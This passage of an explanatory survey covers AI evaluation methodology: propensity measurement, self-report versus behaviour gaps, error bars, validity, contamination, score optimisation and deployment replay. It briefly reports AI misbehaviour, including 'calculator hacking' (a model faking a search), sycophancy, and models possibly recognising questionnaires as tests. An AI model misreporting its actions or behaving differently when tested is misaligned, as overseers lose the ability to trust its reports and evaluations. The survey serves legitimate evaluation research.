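The method estimates θ by maximum likelihood, as in item response theory. One failure on the gambling item doesn't show whether the subject was too reckless or too cautious, but other items can. If the subject also fails an item with bounds −3 and 0 and passes one with bounds −1 and 3, it is probably too cautious. The method uses only whether each answer was right, although the wrong option the subject chose would often be enough to show the direction of the bias.

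Because the formula gives a success probability of 1 at the midpoint, a failure from any other cause, such as misreading the question, counts as evidence of bias. The researchers reduced this problem by writing 1,412 easy multiple-choice items covering four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about).

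OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the intervals using rubrics that describe levels from −3 to +3. It started at 0 and worked outwards, judging at each level whether a subject with that much bias would still usually choose the right option. In one item, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515, and the rated interval is −1 to 3. The upper bound is 3 only because the scale ends there. Even the most cautious possible subject would take the guaranteed $500, but entering 3 as the bound gives a subject at level 3 a 54% chance of doing so. In such cases, the analyst should enter an infinite bound.

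### Shifting twelve models by prompting

The researchers tested ten models from six open-weight families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model took each set of items eight times, once without a system prompt and once with each of seven prompts that asked for a level of bias from −3 to +3.

The estimates mostly followed the prompts. For 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the requested and estimated levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. The correlations were weaker for introversion, where only four models reached 0.9 and a Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.12.

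To test prediction on other tasks, the researchers used 360 questions with accompanying passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage. A model that overreaches will tend to answer the unanswerable ones, and an overly reticent model will withhold answers it could have given. Random forests predicted success from ADeLe's 18 demands alone, or with propensity intervals added. These are the average AUROCs:

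| Requested level of ultracrepidarianism | 18 demands | With the ultracrepidarianism interval | With all four intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (reticent) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 (overreaching) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding the one obviously relevant propensity raised the average by just under 0.02 and helped in 18 of the 27 cases listed. The other three propensities added little, roughly as expected if the intervals contain specific information, because a preference for red should have nothing to do with unanswerable questions.

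A second experiment used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service examinations, none designed around a propensity. Propensity intervals made no reliable difference (a gain of 0.0015) when the forests had trained on items from the same benchmarks. When the researchers held out a whole benchmark, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. Replacing the intervals with their midpoints made predictions on held-out benchmarks worse by 0.007 to 0.008, though for one of the three ways of rounding the midpoints, the difference could be due to chance.

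These gains are small but plausible, and the researchers expect larger ones in long tasks and social settings, which they haven't tested. As with ADeLe, the forests used the items' ratings rather than the values estimated for the models, so their success is only indirect evidence for those values.

### Does a prompted tendency stand in for a natural one?

The prompt for strong risk aversion told the model to override expected value and take the safer option, unless that option meant a significant loss or the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average. Obeying this prompt depends partly on the model's ability to follow a stated decision rule. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* acknowledges this when it says that one small Llama model that failed to overreach on request might have either resisted the prompt or been unable to follow it.

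Results for models without a prompt are much less clear. The paper reports a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and 0 means the estimated propensity explains nothing. For risk aversion, the fit was between 0.81 and 0.86 for all twelve models under the strongest risk-averse prompt. Without a prompt, it was 0.12 or lower for eleven of them. This is partly because the intervals normally contain 0, so a nearly neutral subject gets almost every item right and leaves little variation to explain. The items are good at detecting strong biases, but comparing ordinary models requires items that can distinguish between mild biases.

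Some of the unprompted values are therefore hard to interpret. The paper describes o1 as leaning towards introversion, with an estimate of −0.94, but the standard error is 1.96 and the fit is zero. Llama 3.2's estimated risk aversion was −2.79 without a prompt, which is extreme risk-seeking, but only −0.27 with a prompt asking for absolute risk-seeking. With a prompt asking for no preference either way, it was 1.33, so nobody could have inferred the model's default behaviour from its prompted behaviour.

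Prompting is still a useful check that the instrument responds when a tendency is induced, but it doesn't show that the instrument measures ordinary behaviour accurately. The experiment with six existing benchmarks is better evidence about ordinary behaviour, since those models apparently ran without biasing prompts.

### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, an overlapping team extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, Machiavellianism, respect for tradition and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics and 8,376 items for measuring them. GPT-4o wrote each item to match an intended interval. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, then rated the item with the same rubric, without being given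 that interval.

The two intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and both bounds were within one level on 83.2%. The rate of exact matches ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. It was under 9% for intervals that ended at 0, which the rater tended to extend past 0.

The 83.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater could score 67% without reading the items. The battery uses six intended intervals equally often: −3 to 0, −3 to 1, −3 to 2, −2 to 3, −1 to 3 and 0 to 3. Answering "−2 to 2" every time would be within one level on four of the six. Always giving the same one of the six would match 17% of items exactly. GPT-5.1 beat both baselines, so the items do convey something about their intended levels.

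Romero and colleagues describe this as a check of internal consistency. They didn't estimate any system's propensity, and they had no independent right answer to compare the intervals with, because the items and the ratings both come from the same rubrics. If a rubric for Machiavellianism described ordinary tactlessness, the writer and the rater could agree perfectly and both be wrong. The check also doesn't show that a subject who fails the items would behave badly anywhere else. Every intended interval reaches one end of the scale, so no item was written to detect both too little and too much of a propensity.

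### Asking the model instead

Psychologists often measure people's tendencies with questionnaires, and giving a language model a questionnaire takes far less work than testing it in hundreds of realistic situations. But a questionnaire is useful for measuring propensities only if the model's answers predict its behaviour.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave models standard questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five personality traits, then tested 12 instruction-tuned models on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model is told that some of 32 cards carry penalties and chooses how many to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers record whether it switches to agree with the user. Other tasks measured social bias and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

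Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Instruction training had made the models' questionnaire answers considerably more stable, but stable answers did not guarantee that behaviour would match them.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears. If there were no associations, about 5% of the tests would be significant by chance, so the answers did carry some information, though not in the expected directions. The analysis also compared runs of the same model to see whether those with higher agreeableness scores were more sycophantic. Small differences between runs of one model may be mostly noise, even if large differences between models are real.

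In the same study, telling a model to be agreeable substantially raised its agreeableness score (a coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Explicit decision rules changed what models chose in the risk experiments, whereas a general description of a personality mostly changed how models described themselves. An evaluator who induces a tendency therefore has to check the behaviour itself.

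Even in people, broad personality traits predict particular actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the questionnaire may have been the problem. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five with questions about one specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The study tested 11 models on four tasks.

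When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40, excluding the implicit bias task, while the Big Five's was near zero. On the bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them, with a correlation of −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a mismatch on this task because people show a similar one, but taking the answers at face value would still be badly misleading. Correlations also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

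A model in the same conversation can see its earlier answers and may stay consistent with them. In separate conversations, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour held for implicit bias and honesty but not for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour wasn't consistent across conversations under matched settings, so there was no stable difference for a questionnaire to detect. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those answers.

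Comparisons between models are more relevant to someone choosing one, and their results are also discouraging. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into closely matching scenarios and tested 25 models on four traits. A model's agreement with the statements often did not predict its rank among the models in the scenarios.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked language models about things they do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. The questionnaire gave highly consistent results, but its average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings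 by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. An evaluator who used a language model to check the questionnaire would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

What newer models say they would do still seems to differ from what they do. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how they would handle everyday tasks, repeating each question ten times with the options shuffled. The answers didn't reliably match what each model most often did when it carried out the tasks. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a questionnaire as a test and adjust its answers, and argues for measuring choices across many concrete situations instead. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining many records of each model working as an agent to find stable traits that distinguish it from other models.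 This takes more work than a questionnaire, because someone has to collect and label the records, but it measures what the models do.

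## Error and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and construct validity is the degree to which it captures the attribute it is said to capture. In Contreras's study, the models' questionnaire answers were highly consistent but had almost no relation to how people rated the models' behaviour, so the questionnaire had high reliability but low construct validity.

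An evaluator can repeat a test of a language model by choosing new items, running the same items again, rewording the prompt or changing the grader. These affect the score by different amounts, so an evaluator who wants a more precise result has to find out which of these changes the score most.

### Items and runs

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right. If the evaluator drew the items independently from a larger population of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

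√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. This is roughly how far such a score typically falls from the model's success rate over the whole population. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 61% to 79%.

Items often come in groups. A reading test might have five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong. For groups of *m* items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) times as large as it would be if the items were independent. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is √3, so the standard error is 7.9 points and the interval runs from 54% to 86%, the same as for a test with 33 independent items.

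Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the naive and correct standard errors for Anthropic's models on several benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times the naive one.

Comparing two models on the same items can reduce the error in the estimated difference between them. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 items right and model B gets 62. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the eight-point gap is 6.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Now suppose both models solve the same 58 items, A solves 12 that B fails, and B solves 4 that A fails. Calculated from the item-by-item differences, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points, and the gap just reaches the usual threshold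 for statistical significance.

Running each item several times also helps, but only up to a point. With *K* runs of each of *n* independent items,

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population of items. With 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run, 4.1 for two and 3.5 for four. More runs cannot reduce it below 2.9, because the error from sampling the items remains.

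Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs nearly identical, but Miller advises against using it to reduce error. On true-or-false items, the model then always gives its more likely answer, so it always passes an item it had a 60% chance of getting right and always fails one it had a 40% chance of getting right. This widens the differences between items and, in this example, raises the minimum standard error from 2.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

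Some published confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, such intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated the intervals to include variation between tasks and between harnesses, and they then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

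### Wording and graders

Messing also tested the effect of prompt wording on MMLU, the large multiple-choice benchmark. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy. He excluded a fifth wording, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. So the size of the error from wording depends heavily on which prompts count as versions of the same test.

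Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variance of scores into parts and shows how much each part would shrink under a different design. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to benchmarks on which language models grade the answers. For comparisons between systems, the error variance is

σ²(system × item) / *n*ᵢ + σ²(system × grader) / *n*g + σ²(system × item × grader) / (*n*ᵢ*n*g) + σ²(noise) / (*n*ᵢ*n*g*n*ᵣ)

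where *n*ᵢ is the number of items, *n*g the number of graders and *n*ᵣ the number of times each grader marks each answer. The system × item variance is large if different items suit different systems, and the system × grader variance is large if different graders favour different systems. A grader who is equally strict with every system adds no error here, because the strictness doesn't change the gaps between them. Reliability is then

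σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + error variance)

Suppose a small pilot study finds variances of 4 for systems, 30 for system × item, 2 for system × grader, 10 for the three-way term and 20 for noise. The evaluator can compare designs before paying for any of them:

| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, one grader, each answer marked once | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| The same, with each answer marked twice | 3.0 | 0.57 |
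| The same, with 100 items | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| The same, with two graders | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited items, one grader, each answer marked once | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Adding a second grader to the 50-item test improves its reliability more than adding any number of items, even though system × grader is the smallest of the four error variances. More items reduce only the other three terms.

Anand found this pattern in 350,000 real judgments. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the reliability of a single grader could not exceed 0.60, however many items were used. That limit came from a panel of nine graders, including one that Anand chose because it was weak. With six current models as graders, the limit was just under 0.80, a common threshold for acceptable reliability, and the limits for the other three sets of items were between 0.83 and 0.93. A single modern grader may therefore be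 reliable enough for some benchmarks. But across the four sets, the smallest difference that one grader could detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, which is larger than the median improvement of 0.28 in a sample of published papers.

An evaluator who wants an absolute rate instead of a comparison must also consider how strict the graders are. Messing studied this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which graders decide whether each response is safe. Differences between graders, including differences that depended on the item or the prompt, accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated rate. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no graders, the choice of items accounted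 for about 80% of the variance, so adding items was the better way to reduce error.

None of these calculations can detect a bias that is the same every time. Suppose three systems' answers are equally good but differ in length, and every grader prefers long answers. Every grader gives the systems 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on every item in every run. The error variance is then zero and the reliability is 1, because the formula counts the effect of length as a real difference between the systems. Adding more graders with the same preference would not correct the ranking.

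In Anand's data, the limit on a single grader's reliability rose to 0.986 when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. An evaluator can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders. That won't remove a preference for long answers, which an evaluator can find only with an independent standard, such as careful human judgments of answers matched for length.

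### Scores as inferences

Averaging the right answers on a test may look like plain counting, but using the average to judge capability involves assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper accepted for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describe them as an implicit theory of capability. In classical test theory, the oldest such theory, the observed result on an item is

φ = θ + ε

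where θ is the subject's true score on the item and ε is random error that averages out. Jo and Wilson argue that language models break the second assumption because the wording of an item changes their results systematically. They add a term for it:

φ = θ + *s*(*x*) + ε

Here *s*(*x*) is the effect of wording *x*. Each benchmark item usually has only one wording, and the same few people tend to write all the items, so there is no reason to expect the wording effects to cancel out.

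To see how much the wording of a question matters, researchers ran seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, such as picking the word that rhymes with another or judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they compared the original wording with 20 alternatives.

- The average accuracy with the original wording differed from the average over the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.
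- The direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of one Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model.
- On questions about causation, the original wording put a smaller Qwen model ahead of a larger one, and a smaller Gemma model ahead of a larger one. Both orders reversed when they averaged over the alternatives.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, tested on two tasks with five rewordings per question, mostly showed smaller differences. On one task the differences reached about 8 points. Jo and Wilson present the average over many wordings as a check on robustness. It isn't the true score either, because nobody knows how people would naturally phrase each question.

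They then analysed the small models' results under four theories of capability. Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task was easier for the seven models as a group.

The other two theories estimate separate skills, and their estimates of social reasoning differed. One task asks which film is most similar to a list of others. The simpler theory could explain failures on it only by lowering the estimate of a model's social reasoning. The other theory included world knowledge as a skill, attributed many of the same failures to a lack of it, and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning. Both analyses used the same answers, so more data of the same kind would not have shown which theory was right.

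### What makes a measurement valid

*Measurement to Meaning* asks whether strong results in mathematics show broad reasoning ability or only skill at mathematics tests. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to answer such questions, and they disagree about what validity is.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered attributes for which there is no accepted standard to check a test against. They proposed that researchers set out a network of expected relations between the attribute, other attributes and observable results, and then test those expectations. For a test of mathematical reasoning in language models, the network might include these:

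- Scores fall as problems require more steps.
- Scores agree more closely with other tests of reasoning than with tests of vocabulary.
- Scores stay the same when someone changes the names of the people in the problems.

Each confirmed expectation supports both the test and the theory behind it. If an expectation fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong or the experiment may have been badly run, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

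Samuel Messick, writing mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, treated validity as one overall judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of scores. Earlier psychologists had distinguished several kinds of validity, such as whether a test covers the right content and whether it predicts an outcome. Messick treated these as different kinds of evidence for the same judgement. On his view, a test is valid only for a particular interpretation or use. A score on competition problems could be good evidence that a model can solve such problems but poor evidence that it can check a company's accounts. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as relevant, especially harms caused by a flaw in the test, as when a reading test penalises a dialect.

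Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it. Correlations with other tests can be evidence of validity, but they don't make a test valid, and neither do good consequences.

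Suppose a reasoning benchmark uses problems that are widely available online. Larger models remember more of these problems and reason better, so benchmark scores rise with model size and correlate with scores on other reasoning tests. These results would satisfy a small network of expectations about how a reasoning test should behave. But if memory causes the differences in scores, Borsboom and his colleagues would call the benchmark invalid as a test of reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl could answer that the network was too small and should have included a prediction about scores on new problems. Messick would ask what people use the scores for, since they might still predict success on familiar problems well.

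The accounts differ more sharply if general ability doesn't exist, which the network view of skills allows. The causal condition then rules out any valid measure of it, but Messick could still defend using a general index to choose a model if evidence supported that use.

Truong and Koyejo require a test to meet the causal condition, but they judge whether it does from several kinds of evidence, including evidence about content and consequences, because quite different networks can produce the same data. This combination seems sensible, since the causal condition defines what must be true and the older accounts are more useful for finding out whether it is. Evaluators of AI also have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can change one feature of an item, or retrain a model, and see whether the results change as expected.

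### From a concept to a number

Many disputes about validity begin before anyone has written a test item, because people use the same word for different things. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels to make such differences visible. An evaluator who wanted to measure demeaning text, for example, could go through the levels like this:

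1. The **background concept** is everything people might mean by demeaning text. It includes slurs, but some people would add condescending praise, jokes or insults aimed at one person.
2. The **systematised concept** is an explicit definition, such as "text that presents a social group, or someone as a member of it, as inferior". This excludes ordinary personal insults. The evaluator also has to decide whether it covers a slur that the text quotes in order to condemn it.
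3. The **measurement instrument** is the procedure for applying the definition. It might consist of 1,000 prompts, written instructions with examples, and a language model that labels each reply.
4. The **measurements** are the labels. If 30 replies are demeaning by the grader's standard, the evaluator may report a rate of 3%.

Suppose another evaluator reports 8% for the same system. The two evaluators may have used different definitions, and both figures could be right. Or they may have used the same definition but different instruments. A grader that checks for slurs will miss a reply that calls someone "surprisingly articulate for an immigrant", and it may wrongly flag a history lesson that quotes racist propaganda. Improving the grader would fix these errors but not settle a disagreement about the definition.

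Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. This leaves the definition implicit in the choice of prompts and the grader's instructions. Stating the definition separately also lets people without technical training, such as members of the groups the text describes, join the debate.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark creators take such steps. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks.

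| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Chose items only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned a concept whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. Choosing convenient items can also bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

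The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out many benchmarks that companies released themselves. But these limitations are unlikely to account for the low figure for statistics. Anand's later audit of 628 papers found something similar, with fewer than a quarter stating whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

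### Training on the test

A model may have seen a benchmark's items during training, which researchers call contamination. If a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to 20% of the test, its expected score is 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 60% = 68%. A larger test with the same share of memorised items would have a smaller standard error, but the model's expected score would still be eight points too high.

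The clearest way to detect contamination is to test models on new items of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops were generally more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text, as expected if they had memorised some of it. These results suggest that contamination inflated some scores, but they don't support attributing all progress on the benchmark to memorisation.

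Bean and colleagues point out that choosing techniques because they raise a benchmark's score can have much the same effect as training on its items. They recommend that benchmark creators keep some items secret and include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. A canary string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't stop them from choosing techniques to suit the benchmark.

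### Faulty items

In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-bench Verified, a system receives a description of a real software problem and has to change the code to fix it, and automated tests decide whether the change works. The audit focused on 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

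OpenAI deliberately chose problems where faults were likely, so the 59.4% doesn't estimate the fault rate for the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If the tests for those problems reject every solution except the expected one, a system that solved all 500 problems correctly in its own way would score at most 84%. To score higher, it would have to guess or remember expected solutions, so contamination and faulty problems together distort scores more than either would alone.

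Faulty problems also matter more as systems improve. A system that scores 40% has failed 300 problems, at most 82 of which are known to be faulty. A system that scores 80% has failed only 100, so the known faults could account for most of its failures.

### Optimising the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. Truong and Koyejo argue that this problem grows as more people rely on a benchmark, because investors, buyers and regulators give developers more reasons to raise the score by any means available.

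A developer can raise its reported score by testing many variants of a model. Messing discusses Meta's private testing of 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta published only the best result. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. That would be about nine points on the 100-item test described earlier.

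Messing estimated the effect on Chatbot Arena's scale, where a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time. With a few thousand votes per model, the best of 27 models would gain about 10 points if people voted, but 41 if a single language model with one prompt replaced the voters. Averaging over three graders and five prompts would reduce the 41-point gain to 7. Collecting more votes reduces the luck that a developer can exploit, but it doesn't remove the quirks of a single grader.

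Other methods change the model. Messing cites an analysis that found training on Chatbot Arena's data improved results on similar comparisons by up to 112%, without corresponding gains on other benchmarks. The models did become better at winning votes, but a buyer who took the score as a sign of general quality would have been misled.

### Can a flawed benchmark still rank systems?

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and reply that developers mainly need to know which system is better. Jo and Wilson discuss a version of this view, in which benchmarks are engineering tools that should be quick and simple. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides good evidence for it. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, and found that accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but models that did better on the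 original images mostly did better on the new ones too.

A flaw in a benchmark doesn't change the ranking of systems if it affects them all in the same way. Suppose 16.4% of a benchmark's items are faulty, and systems A and B solve 90% and 80% of the sound ones. If both fail all the faulty items, they score 75% and 67%, and A still ranks first. But if B has seen the expected answers to the faulty items in training, it scores 83% and overtakes A. The argument that a flawed benchmark still ranks systems correctly therefore assumes that its flaws affect them all in the same way. Contamination and optimisation usually don't, because developers differ in their training data and in how hard they optimise for a benchmark.

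Rankings are also less stable near the top, where readers usually care most about them. Messing cites studies in which reordering answer choices moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard, and in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that rankings depend on which benchmarks people choose. A flawed benchmark can therefore be good evidence that one system is much better than another, but weak evidence about which of two closely ranked systems is better.

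A correct ranking is not enough for every decision. A hospital that wants to know whether the best available system makes few enough mistakes needs its error rate. If faulty items or memorised answers have shifted every system's score by the same amount, the ranking will still be correct, but the hospital may make the wrong choice.

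## Measuring in a particular context of operation

A hospital choosing a dictation program needs the error rate for its own doctors, with its own staff checking the text. That rate depends on which situations come up there and how often, and the harm depends on what people do with the output. If *s* is a kind of situation, the success rate in context *c* is

P(success in *c*) = Σ *w*_c(*s*) · P(success | *s*)

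where *w*_c(*s*) is the share of cases in that context that are of kind *s*. This is the response curve averaged over the situations that occur there. The formula works like a benchmark average, except that the weights come from the setting and not from whoever wrote the benchmark.

Suppose a tax chatbot serves both accountants and people filing their first return. Its chance of answering correctly depends on how complicated the question is and whether the user mentions every relevant fact.

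| | Routine, all facts given | Routine, fact missing | Complicated, all facts given | Complicated, fact missing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 95% | 60% | 70% | 20% | |
| Accountants' questions | 30% | 5% | 60% | 5% | 74.5% |
| First-time filers' questions | 30% | 50% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

The accountants ask far more complicated questions but still get better answers, because they seldom leave anything out. They may also be better at noticing mistakes. If accountants catch 80% of the wrong answers and first-time filers catch 10%, then 5.1% of the accountants' questions and 31.5% of the filers' lead to an uncaught error. That makes the filers' risk about six times as high, although their answers are only about ten percentage points less accurate.

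The calculation assumes that the chatbot does equally well for both groups in the same kind of situation. That could be wrong if, for example, accountants' technical vocabulary leads the chatbot to better sources. The evaluator would then have to include users' wording in the list of features or measure each group directly.

### Four ways to measure in context

| Method | What stays fixed | Gain in realism | Loss of control |
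|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic simulation | The scenarios, the simulated users and the tools' replies | The system works through whole tasks in something like its real software | Small, but simulated users and tools may behave unlike real ones |
| Randomised trial | The rules of the trial, with chance deciding who gets the system | Real people do real work | People decide how to use the system, and some drop out |
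| Replay of usage records | The conversation up to the point of replay | The requests come from real users | The evaluator can't choose the situations, and users can't react to the new answers |
| Monitoring in operation | At most, the way of grading | Everything is real | Users, tasks and software can all change at once |

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulation to screen its AI customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), 100 simulated runs take under ten minutes. The agent chooses its own tools, but tools that depend on live records return invented replies in the right format. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers. Simulation can't show what the real tools would have done, so Nubank still bases deployment decisions on live results.

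OpenAI measures its models in situations taken from real usage. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure they applied to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
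3. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a predicted rate for each.
4. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

Random sampling supplies the weights *w*_c automatically, at least for the recent past. The main limitation is that each replay ends after one reply, so the user never responds to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

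The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. To trace such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so a large gap between the replayed and real rates pointed to the replay software. That software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

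Replay is harder when a model edits files or uses websites, because the evaluator can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools for about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They then showed a second model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, where guessing would give 50%, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A better judge might still distinguish the simulated continuations from the real ones.

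Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent records. Even with the best records, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a million replays.

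Monitoring avoids the problems of imitating real use, but it detects failures only after users have encountered them, and the causes are hard to separate. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes in the system prompt or in what people asked may explain some of this variation.

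Grader errors matter much more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 conversations in 100,000 contain misbehaviour, and the grader flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will report about 110 cases, 11 times the true number. A forecast made with the same grader could match this figure almost exactly, so agreement between the forecast and monitoring doesn't show that either rate is right.

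### Novices in a biology laboratory

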